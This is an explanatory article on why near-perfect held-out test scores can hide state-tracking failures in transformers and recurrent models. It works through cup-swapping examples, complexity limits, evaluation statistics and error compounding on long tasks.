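# How held-out in-distribution tests saturate and hide state-tracking failures in sequence models

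## State tracking, held-out tests and saturation

State tracking means working out the current state of a situation from the sequence of updates that led to it. A chess program does this when it works out the board position from a list of moves, and a reader does it when keeping track of which characters are in a room. In machine learning, state tracking is done by sequence models, which take in a series of inputs (words, moves, commands) in order and produce outputs along the way. Researchers usually test these models on new examples from the same source as the training data. A near-perfect score on such a test is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has learned how the situation changes.

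### Three cups

Put a ball, a coin and a key under three cups in a row, then swap the cups two at a time.

| Step | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ball | coin | key |
| Swap left and middle | coin | ball | key |
| Swap middle and right | coin | key | ball |
| Swap left and right | ball | key | coin |
| Swap left and middle | key | ball | coin |

Anyone who knows the last row can forget the four swaps, because the swaps affect what comes next only through that row. The row is the *state*, which is everything one needs to know about the past to work out what later inputs will do. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the state as a "sufficient statistic" of a system's history. What belongs to the state depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting only the ball's position takes three states. In chess, the state must include whose turn it is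 and which castling rights remain, as well as the placement of the pieces, because all of these affect which moves are legal.

The *update rule*, sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), gives the state sₜ after step t from the previous state sₜ₋₁ and the current input xₜ. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) defines state tracking through a rule of this form. A model receives the inputs one at a time and must hold enough information to recover the state at every step. The three cups have six arrangements and three possible swaps, so eighteen cases cover the rule completely. But there are about 3.5 billion different sequences of twenty swaps, and a model that has not learned the eighteen cases needs some other way to handle those sequences.

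Mathematicians call the pure form of this task the *word problem*, where a "word" is a string of algebraic elements. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) defines it for a finite monoid, which is a finite set with an associative multiplication and an identity element that changes nothing. The task is to compute the product m₀ · m₁ · … · mₖ for sequences of any length. A group is a monoid in which every element also has an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group, S₃, and each swap of two cups is one of its elements. Multiplying the swaps in order gives the net rearrangement, which determines the final row of the table. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) calls each rearrangement, such as a cup swap, an action and the running product a state.

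Order matters here. Reversing the first two swaps leaves key, ball, coin instead of coin, key, ball. Researchers often use five objects, which have 120 arrangements, instead of three, because the five-object case is known to be hard in complexity theory. They like such tasks because the same structure appears in ordinary material, such as a story in which people trade coins or a program in which variables exchange values. In a word problem, as Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, an experimenter can also set the number of states and the sequence length separately, without requiring the model to understand language.

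The simplest nontrivial state-tracking task is *parity*, which has two states. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it with a light switch. An input of 1 flips the switch, an input of 0 leaves it alone, and the task is to say whether the light is on at the end. If the light is off at the start, it ends up on only when the number of 1s is odd, so the sequence 0011 leaves it off. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, but changing any one of them reverses the answer. A model that fails to count a single 1 in a thousand inputs therefore gets the answer wrong.

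### How the models carry the past

A *transformer*, the design behind most large language models, turns each input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines the vector at one position with those at all earlier positions, using weights that depend on their content. The number of layers is fixed, however long the sequence is. To report the cups after swap 20, a transformer can compute the arrangement from all twenty swaps. It can use intermediate results from earlier positions, but only those from lower layers, so it cannot simply take the finished answer for swap 19 and apply one more swap within the same stack.

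A *recurrent model*, by contrast, carries a hidden state, also a vector, and computes a new one from the old one and the latest input: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). After reading a swap, the model has only what its hidden state retains of that swap. It tracks state if the state of the cups can be recovered from the hidden state. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this pushes a recurrent model towards step-by-step updates, because it can't go back and recalculate later. They call this tendency an "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof. Recurrent models look like the natural choice for the task because their formula has the same form as the update rule. Their drawback is slower training, since each hidden state can be computed only after the one before it.

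*Linear recurrent models* avoid the wait by restricting f. As Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, write it, the update is

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),

where the model computes the matrix A and the added term B from the current input. Two such steps in a row amount to one step of the same kind, so a computer can combine many pairs of steps at once instead of working strictly from left to right. Mamba, DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet belong to this family and differ mainly in the matrices they allow. The choice of matrices has consequences. A single number h can track parity if it starts at 1 and the model multiplies it by −1 for every input of 1 and by 1 for every input of 0, since the sign then records the state. A model whose multipliers cannot be negative does not have this solution available.

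A recurrent layer's fixed-size hidden state makes long sequences more efficient to process but limits exact recall. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), this is why recent language models increasingly alternate recurrent layers with attention layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, has 69 linear recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues for including Gated DeltaNet layers partly on the ground that they can express state-tracking problems that transformers cannot. Model developers are now choosing between these designs and need tests that can distinguish them.

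### What a held-out test measures

The standard procedure splits a data set into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Its builders use a validation set (also called a development set) to compare settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set for the final score. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course page, gives the basic reason for testing on separate data. If the evaluation used only training examples, a lookup table that stored them would score 100%, even though it could not handle any other example.

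Testing on held-out data took some time to become routine. In *fairness and machine learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) quote a complaint from a 1973 pattern recognition textbook that early researchers, short of data, often tested a classifier on the same examples they had used to design it. The textbook also warned of the less obvious mistake of repeatedly refining a classifier in response to its test results until the test set in effect becomes training data. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate validation set for those refinements. Barocas and colleagues date the spread of train-test splits to the late 1980s, when the UCI repository began sharing data sets among researchers and the TIMIT speech collection came with a ready-made split.

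The examples in a data set come from a source, such as a website's archive of games or a program that generates random sequences. The source's distribution describes how likely it is to produce each possible example. A *held-out in-distribution test* uses examples that played no part in training but come from the same source as the training data. If the n test examples are independent draws from the source, and nobody used them to build the model, then the expected test score equals the model's average accuracy on that source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured score differs from that average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 test examples, the measured score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true average at least 95% of the time. The bound fails for a score on the training data, as *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains, because the training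 procedure picked the model for doing well on those examples.

The guarantee covers only average accuracy on data from one source. If a performer leaves the right-hand cup alone in 999 games out of 1,000, a model trained on recordings of this performer might learn to follow swaps of the left and middle cups and ignore all other swaps. That model would get twelve of the eighteen cases of the update rule wrong. A held-out test on new recordings of the same performer would still correctly measure its accuracy as 99.9%.

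If each swap is instead chosen at random from the three possible ones, the right-hand cup stays put throughout a ten-swap game only once in 59,049 games, and the model gives the right arrangement about one time in six, no better than guessing. This second test is an *out-of-distribution test*, which draws its examples differently from the training data but keeps the update rule the same. The test is fair because a model that had learned the rule would do just as well on it. The two main ways to make such a test are to use sequences longer than any in the training data, which tests *length generalization*, and to change which inputs and states come up. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) takes the second approach, using random legal chess moves alongside held-out human games.

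In other fields, too, scores depend on the source of the test data, even when the change is slight. Barocas and colleagues describe an attempt by Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar to rebuild the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks by the original procedure. Every model scored lower on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings carry over from one data set to another much better than scores do. This helps anyone who wants to compare models, provided the test still produces a ranking.

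### When every model scores above 99%

A test reaches *saturation* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the models it compares. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the leading models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the ceiling, which it estimates from the best score so far. If the leading models have similar scores well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better method may end.

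MNIST, a 1998 data set of handwritten digits, is the textbook case of saturation. Current methods classify about 99.87% of the digits correctly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which calls the benchmark essentially "solved". That is about 13 mistakes in a test set of 10,000 images. Tests designed to be hard now saturate quickly too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the most difficult tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

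Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark was a valid measure of a task, its saturation means that the task can count as solved. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, because people follow no exact rule when they write a 7, and the goal is accuracy on typical handwriting. State tracking does have an exact rule, and a model can get much of that rule wrong while still matching it on nearly everything a source produces. For example, in a held-out test of 1,000 of the performer's games, the model that ignores the right-hand cup is expected to get only one more game wrong than a model that has learned all eighteen cases.

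When a transformer and several recurrent models all score above 99% on held-out sequences, all of them may have learned the update rule, or only some of them may have. Each may instead have found a different computation that agrees with the rule on sequences like those in training.

Ebrahimi and colleagues accept in principle that one can rely on in-distribution accuracy alone for a model trained on every length it will ever encounter, but they object that it is hard to say how much data would be "enough" as sequences lengthen and states multiply. The choice of test matters to anyone choosing a model to carry out a long series of actions, such as a software agent that edits files or operates an interface. Its actions may soon lead to situations that the training data seldom contained, and an error in the state persists. If the record of the cups is wrong after the third swap, it stays wrong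 to the end even if the model handles every later swap perfectly.

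## Theory: how a model can score near 100% without the update rule

### An average over one source

The model that ignores the right-hand cup can score near 100% because a held-out score is an average. Suppose a model is right on every sequence except those in some region D, and the source produces a sequence from D with probability d. Then the model's error rate is at most d, even if it fails on all of D. The number of sequences in D doesn't affect this bound. In ten-swap games with the performer, D contains 59,048 of the 59,049 possible sequences, but d is 0.001.

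A short calculation gives the effect of changing the source. Let P(x) be the probability that the training source produces the sequence x, and Q(x) the probability that another source does. Let e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

error under Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x) e(x) ≤ M × (error under P),

where M is the largest value of the *density ratio* Q(x)/P(x). If the new source makes no sequence more than twice as likely as the old one did, the error at most doubles, and a model with 99.9% accuracy keeps at least 99.8%.

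For the cups, M is much larger. Suppose that in the one game per thousand where the performer moves the right-hand cup, all 59,048 sequences are equally likely. Each is then about 1,000 times as likely under random swapping as in the performer's games, so M is about 1,000. The model gets about one in six of these games right by luck, so its error on the performer's games is about 0.083%. The bound on its error under random swapping is 1,000 times that, or 83%, which is also its actual error. The bound therefore can't be tightened in general.

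The calculation divides by P(x), so it fails if the new source produces sequences that the old one never produces. Suppose the games start from all six arrangements, but the performer never touches the right-hand cup. The recordings then determine only six of the update rule's eighteen cases. Each of the other twelve has six possible answers, so 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, update rules score 100% on new recordings of the same performer, and only one of them is correct.

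Sequences longer than any in training always fall outside the training source in this way. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, point out that a long line of theory on distribution shift assumes the training source could have produced every test example. They prove that certain models generalize to longer sequences and to new combinations of familiar inputs, but the proofs assume limited model capacity and unlimited, diverse training data. Their simplest case allows only a finite number of candidate functions. Every wrong candidate makes its first mistake at some length, so training sequences that reach the largest of these lengths will expose them all. That length depends on the candidates and can't be inferred from a high score at the current length.

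### Composing updates in parallel

A model can also be right on every sequence up to a certain length, including rare ones, and still fail on longer ones. This is possible because composing updates is associative, meaning that updates can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. For example, combining swaps 2 and 3 first and then applying the result after swap 1 has the same effect as applying the three swaps one at a time.

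We add four more swaps to the four from the cup game: middle and right, left and middle, left and right, middle and right. We write each rearrangement as three digits that give the old positions of the objects now on the left, in the middle and on the right. Swapping left and middle is 213, because the object now on the left came from position 2.

| Stage | Rearrangements |
|---|---|
| Eight swaps | 213, 132, 321, 213, 132, 213, 321, 132 |
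| After round 1 | 231, 231, 312, 312 |
| After round 2 | 312, 231 |
| After round 3 | 123 |

Each round combines neighbouring pairs, and all the pairs in a round can be combined at the same time. After round 2, the first entry is 312, which is the key, ball, coin row that the first four swaps produced. After round 3, the answer is 123, so the eight swaps put everything back where it started. Applying the swaps one at a time would have taken eight steps instead of three rounds. A thousand swaps would take a thousand steps or ten rounds, and a million would take a million steps or twenty rounds.

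A transformer can carry out one such round per layer. Attention fetches a product from an earlier position, and the rest of the layer looks up the combined result in a multiplication table. To get the state after every swap, not just the last, each position combines its update with the previous one, then combines the result with the product from two positions back, then four, then eight.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that this works for any update rule on a finite set of states. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length T, and the width depends on the number of states, not on T. The paper calls any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the sequence length a shortcut, which is broader than the usual meaning. Such a solution makes no mistakes at length T. But a trained network has a fixed number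 of layers, and the construction needs another round every time the length doubles, so the same computation gives wrong answers once the sequences are too long for those layers.

Many rules allow an even shallower solution, whose depth does not depend on T. For parity, one attention layer is enough. The attention averages the inputs to count the 1s, and the rest of the layer computes whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues extended the constant-depth result to every *solvable* rule using a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks an update rule into simple components. The components of a solvable rule are counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that new values overwrite.

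The counter is the weak point of these constructions because the network has to store which totals are odd and which are even, so it must have seen those totals in training. If a network is trained on sequences of 100 fair coin flips and its stored table covers totals from 35 to 65, it scores at least 99.8% on a held-out test, because 99.8% of such sequences have a total in that range. It does so without having learned the update rule for parity, which has only four cases. When 1s come up four times in five instead, more than 99.9% of sequences have totals outside the table.

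Some shortcuts exploit the structure of a particular task. In one task, a walker moves along a row of n cells with a wall at each end, and a step into a wall does nothing. Adding up all the steps can give the wrong position because the sum includes steps into walls. But every step after the last contact with a wall moves the walker, so a model can find the walker's position by locating that contact and adding up the steps since then. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a max-pooling operation can do this in two layers for any n and any sequence length T.

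### Where a fixed number of layers runs out

Parity and the three cups are solvable, so a constant number of layers can be enough for them. Five objects are different for reasons that come from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the networks of simple logic gates that can solve them. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of constant depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows polynomially with that length. These circuits can include gates that output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. The class NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

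Earlier work had shown that fixed-depth transformers with realistic numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem for S₅, the group of all rearrangements of five objects, is as hard as anything in NC¹. Li and colleagues write that any other state-tracking problem in this family can be converted into tracking permutations. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the S₅ word problem at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same.

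The proof that five objects are so hard builds logic gates from rearrangements. In an AND gate, "true" is a rearrangement a for the first input and b for the second, and "false" is the rearrangement that changes nothing. The gate applies the first input, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If either input is "false", everything cancels. If both are "true", the result is aba⁻¹b⁻¹. With five objects, a and b can be chosen so that this is the same kind of rearrangement as they are, which lets the output feed into another gate, and so on to any depth. This fails with three objects, because the first gate's output is always a rotation of all three or no change. The order of rotations doesn't matter, so feeding two of these outputs into another gate always gives "no change".

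Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and an older relative, S4, have the same limit as transformers, even though they carry a hidden state forward. In S4 the matrix that updates the hidden state is the same at every step. In Mamba it is diagonal, so multiplying the matrices only requires multiplying their diagonal entries. TC⁰ circuits can compute the product in parallel in both cases. A recurrent model with a nonlinear update does not have this limit and can solve S₅ in one layer, as can a linear recurrent model whose update matrices are sufficiently general and depend on the input.

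Tracking the board in chess is as hard as tracking S₅ if each move is written only as a starting square and a target square. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a board that has a black rook and four black queens along the back rank. A series of twelve moves, in which White only moves one piece back and forth, swaps two of the five black pieces. Any sequence of swaps can therefore be written as a series of chess moves that is legal apart from the rule on repeated positions. Ordinary games do not look like this, so the result does not imply that a model will make mistakes on human games.

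In word problems, failures also occur on random inputs, not only on contrived ones. Any sequence of group elements can be made uniformly random by inserting a random element and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, multiplying each into the element next to it, and multiplying the last element by one more random element, which is later removed from the answer. If a model got most random sequences right, a majority vote over many randomized versions of a hard sequence would therefore solve that sequence too. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves hardness on uniformly random inputs for A₅, a subgroup of S₅ with 60 elements, under a slightly stronger version of the usual assumption. A held-out test should therefore catch a fixed-depth model if its random sequences are long enough, but it is hard to know what length is enough.

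*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that, for any update rule on a finite set of states, there is a transformer with d layers that makes no mistakes on sequences of up to 2^((d−9)/4) inputs. With 49 layers that is 1,024 inputs, and every four extra layers double it. This is a guaranteed minimum, and the true limits may be higher. A 49-layer transformer can therefore in principle score 100% on a 1,000-step test of S₅, although it must fail at some greater length if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Larger models usually have more layers, so a larger model may first fail well beyond the end of a test that a smaller one visibly fails. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments indicate that trained transformers may need depth to grow logarithmically with sequence length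 for some rules.

### Four levels of difficulty

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, each including the ones before it, and matches them to kinds of assignment in a computer program. This gives a more detailed account of which models can express an update rule at every length than dividing problems into S₅ and non-S₅.

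| Level | Line of code | What the update does | Models known to express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | sets a value once and for all | fixed-precision transformers |
| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | overwrites a value with a new constant | Gated DeltaNet, even with nonnegative eigenvalues only |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | changes a value based on itself, wrapping around at some maximum | idealized transformers with averaging attention and logarithmic precision |
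| General finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | swaps values between variables | nonlinear recurrent models; Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues |

At the r-trivial level, the system never returns to a state it has left. At the aperiodic level, it may return, but repeating the same input eventually stops having any effect, as when a program repeatedly sets x to 2. Parity doesn't meet this condition because every further 1 flips the state again, so it belongs to the soluble (solvable) level. S₅ belongs to the top level.

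The level a transformer reaches depends on how precisely it stores numbers. With a fixed number of bits, transformers can express all r-trivial problems, and whether they can express more depends on how they do arithmetic. With standard left-to-right floating-point addition, they can also express some aperiodic problems. With extra precision inside the attention operation, they can express some aperiodic problems but not all. Researchers also expect transformers to generalize to longer sequences on this intermediate class, so they may fail even at tracking variables that are repeatedly overwritten. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, and attention spreads evenly over the best-matching positions, transformers can express exactly the soluble problems, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Nobody knows whether the ordinary softmax attention in real transformers can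 do the same.

Recurrent models can overwrite values more easily than transformers. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, found that state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, have straightforward solutions for aperiodic problems that transformers struggle to represent exactly. In Gated DeltaNet, each input selects one direction in the hidden state and multiplies the part of the state along it by 1 − β, which is an *eigenvalue* of the update matrix. With β = 1, the model erases the old value so that it can write a new one, which is all that the aperiodic level requires. If β can go up to 2, the factor can be −1, which reflects the state. Such a reflection can swap two coordinates of the hidden state, as in the last line of code in the table.

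Researchers had thought that without negative eigenvalues these models could not track parity. Grazzi and colleagues proved it in 2025 for linear recurrent models, but their proof assumes exact arithmetic. The 2026 paper on the hierarchy gives a counterexample that works because computers round. Suppose that every product is rounded to two decimal places and that each input of 1 multiplies the hidden state by the matrix

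A = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64],

whose eigenvalues are 0 and 1. Start with the state (0.12, 0.15). The products for the first coordinate are 0.0432 and 0.072, which round to 0.04 and 0.07 and add up to 0.11. For the second coordinate, 0.0576 and 0.096 round to 0.06 and 0.10 and add up to 0.16. The new state is (0.11, 0.16), and the same calculation turns that back into (0.12, 0.15). The model alternates between the two states and so records whether the number of 1s is odd. In exact arithmetic, applying A a second time would change nothing.

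The paper also gives an example for more general linear recurrent models that needs no rounding. Two matrices that each have 1 as their only eigenvalue can have a product that acts as a rotation, returning to its starting point after six repetitions. The restriction to nonnegative eigenvalues is therefore weaker than it looked, and the paper leaves open exactly what Gated DeltaNet can do under it. This analysis followed the unexpected success of such models on the soluble tasks in StateBench, the paper's benchmark.

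All four levels concern sequences of any length. On a test with a maximum length, a deep enough transformer can score perfectly at every level and match a recurrent model that has no length limit.

### Valid moves without a board

The tests described so far require the model to output the state itself. Many sequence models instead learn to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next move in a game, and researchers check whether the predicted move is legal. A model can do very well on this check without tracking the state.

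*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, which hold up to n discs each, until the board is full. Getting four in a row doesn't end the game. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is valid if its column still has room. A "model" that ignores all previous moves and picks one of the seven columns at random is certain to make a valid move whenever no column is full. No column is full in n⁷ of the (n + 1)⁷ possible states, which is 99.3% of them when n = 1,000.

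The test is lenient because most states permit the same next moves. For example, an empty board and a board with one disc in the first column both allow all seven moves, and they continue to do so for hundreds of moves afterwards. The shortest sequence that separates them is 1,000 discs dropped in the first column, which fit on the empty board but overflow the other by one.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that if no simpler description of the system could merge two states, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are valid from both states the *Myhill–Nerode interior*. The *boundary* consists of the continuations that are valid from the first state but become invalid from the second only at the last step. In an example with two smaller boards, the shortest boundary sequence has 4 moves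 and the longest has 30, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves lie in the interior. A test that checks a single next move reaches the boundary only if it is one move away.

The random player's predictions never depend on the board, so it accepts the same continuations in every state and finds none of the boundary sequences that separate two states. Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into scores for whether a model treats histories that lead to the same state as equivalent and distinguishes those that lead to different states. They applied the scores to taxi routes and Othello.

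They also prove that a model whose next-step predictions are exactly right has recovered the system, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Predictions are "exactly right" if, after every valid history, the model gives positive probability to every valid next item and zero probability to every invalid one. The proof extends sequences one item at a time. If the model allows exactly the right first items, and exactly the right second items after each of those, then it allows exactly the right two-item sequences, and so on for any length. Such a model must distinguish between any two different states, because it has to accept some continuation from one that it rejects from the other.

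The two results are compatible because the second requires correct predictions after *every* history, however unlikely. The random player goes wrong only when at least one column is full. Those are less than 1% of the states, but they are the only ones where a correct prediction depends on the board. A measured accuracy of 99.9%, or even 100% on a finite sample, therefore does not meet the second result's condition. Tests that require the full state at every step, as word problems usually do, avoid this weakness but still have the problems of rare sequences and limited length.

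### What can exist and what training finds

These proofs show which computations a network could carry out if someone set its weights by hand. Training searches for weights that fit the data, and it may miss a solution that exists or find one that appears in no proof. Liu and colleagues treat the two questions separately. Problems related to finding their constant-depth solutions are very hard in the worst case, yet ordinary training produced accurate shallow transformers. They do not claim that these networks work as the proofs describe. Later studies that looked inside trained networks found some solutions that were only partly right.

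Merrill and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, where models did worse than the theory allows. They measured how many layers a model needs to reach 90% accuracy as sequences get longer. For A₅, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more and more layers, as the theory predicts. But the same happened with A₄ × Z₅, a solvable group of the same size for which the theory allows a constant number of layers. They suggested that these models may be unable to express the constant-depth solution, or may be able to express it but fail to learn it. For transformers, the 2026 hierarchy makes the second explanation more likely, since its idealized transformers can handle problems over any solvable group. The constant number of layers may still be large, though. The construction in that paper uses eight layers for each prime counter, and A₄ × Z₅ breaks down into four of them, which makes 32 layers.

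Recurrent models have this problem too. A single nonlinear recurrent layer can express the correct rule for the three cups at any length, but it can also express the roughly 2.2 billion other rules that fit the recordings of a performer who never touches the right-hand cup.

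## Statistics: what scores near the ceiling can still tell apart

### Why the gap disappears

A held-out score comes from a finite number of sequences, so part of any gap between two models' scores is due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent sequences typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the *standard error*. If two models are tested on separate sequences, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table gives three examples with 1,000 sequences per model. In each, one model makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

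| True accuracies | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 10 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.6 |

Researchers usually treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors wide, which happens by chance about one time in twenty when two models are equally good. The first pair passes easily, the second passes about half the time, and the third will rarely pass. When both error rates fall to a tenth, the gap also falls to a tenth, but its standard error falls only to about a third, so the test needs ten times as many sequences to compensate. The third pair needs about 11,500 sequences per model before the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors.

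The usual standard error formula also fails at the ceiling. A model that gets every sequence right has a measured accuracy of 1, so its standard error is zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian interval instead. In the paper's simulations of tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For 1,000 correct sequences out of 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 99.6% to 100%.

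All these intervals assume independent observations. The 70 states in one sequence are not independent, because a model that loses track at update 20 may get the next 50 states wrong for the same reason. A thousand such sequences are therefore closer to 1,000 observations than to 70,000. Training also adds variation, which extra test sequences cannot remove. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which draws on 30 benchmarks and 375 language models, measures how much scores fluctuate between training steps. It finds that small experiments are a better guide for choosing between designs when the benchmark separates models widely relative to this noise.

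### One error in 10,000 updates or one in 100,000

Take two models that track the same state. The weaker one gets one update in 10,000 wrong, and the stronger one gets one in 100,000 wrong. Assume that every update carries the same risk ε, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever repairs a wrong state. The probability of being right at every step of a sequence of T updates is then

(1 − ε)ᵀ ≈ e^(−εT).

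| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences with an error, out of 1,000 with 70 updates | 7 | 0.7 |
| Whole-sequence accuracy at 70 updates | 99.3% | 99.93% |
| Whole-sequence accuracy at 10,000 updates | 37% | 90% |
| Length at which half the sequences are still right | about 6,900 | about 69,000 |

On the short test, a typical result would be seven failures for one model and one for the other. If the models were equally good, eight failures would still split at least that unevenly about 7% of the time, so this result would not count as significant. An exact comparison of the two failure counts would find a significant difference in only about half of such tests, even though one model errs ten times as often as the other. At 10,000 updates, twenty sequences per model would almost always be enough to find one, because each sequence contains 143 times as many updates, even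 though the individual updates are no harder.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for the length at which a model's success rate falls to s, which it calls the horizon length. Under the same assumptions, this length is ln(s)/ln(1 − ε). Raising accuracy per update from 99.99% to 99.999%, a gain of only 0.009 percentage points, makes the horizon ten times as long.

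### When errors cluster or get repaired

Errors need not follow this pattern. Whatever the pattern, the probability of completing T updates without an error is

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T),

where λₜ is the probability that the first error comes at update t, given that there was none before. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this general form and treat a constant error rate only as a baseline.

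Suppose a third model makes no errors on 90% of sequences and gets one update in 1,000 wrong on the other 10%, perhaps those that begin in an unusual position. Its average error rate is one in 10,000, the same as the weaker model's. On the short test it fails on 6.8 sequences out of 1,000, which is too close to the weaker model's failure rate to tell the two apart. But at 10,000 updates it gets 90% of sequences right, as many as the stronger model. Predicting accuracy on long sequences from a short test therefore requires an assumption about how errors are spread across sequences.

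Errors may also cluster within a sequence. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors in generated text occur mostly at a few key tokens (words or pieces of words). If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, accuracy falls more slowly than (1 − ε)ᵀ. This slower decline is less likely in a group word problem, where every element except the identity changes the answer, so the number of updates that matter grows in proportion to the length.

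Repair makes a larger difference. If the weaker model had a 1% chance of repairing a wrong state at each update, its state would be right about 99% of the time even in very long sequences. Whole-sequence accuracy at 10,000 updates would still be 37%, because it counts a sequence as wrong after a single error. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a process in which an error first contaminates the state and may later cause irreversible failure. With a 3% risk of contamination per step and a 5% risk of failure per step while contaminated, about 10% of runs reach 100 steps without failing. A 25% chance of repair per step raises this to about 60%.

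Under some update rules, a later update can undo an earlier mistake. The assignment `x = 4` erases any earlier mistake about x. In the cup game, correct swaps preserve an earlier mistake, and only another error can cancel it. In parity, any second error cancels the first, so the weaker model's final answer after 10,000 updates is right 57% of the time, compared with 37% if errors never cancelled. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

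### Measurements on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions on language models with a running sum. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to the total, which served as the state. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this, which is too high to fit a near-perfect first turn. The error rate rose during the runs.

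To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was highest when the record was fully correct and fell as they added mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but mistakes in the record still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect.

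A second experiment gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, the error rates per step would be about one in 9,800, one in 1,900 and one in 540. All three 2025 models would then be more than 99.8% accurate per step, even though GPT-5's longest list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The conversion is rough because a model can add the numbers in any order and need not add them one at a time.

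A long run without errors is evidence only about the conditions of that run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process ledgers of 400 records while counting them. Across 20 runs, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps. If the steps were independent, this would put the error rate below about one in 2,700 with 95% confidence. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, although the rule was still to add one. Serval also raised the counter in the model's own earlier answer by ten in a separate experiment. The model kept counting from the wrong value in every run, as the formula's no-repair assumption implies. A reminder of the true count before each record corrected the counter within two steps.

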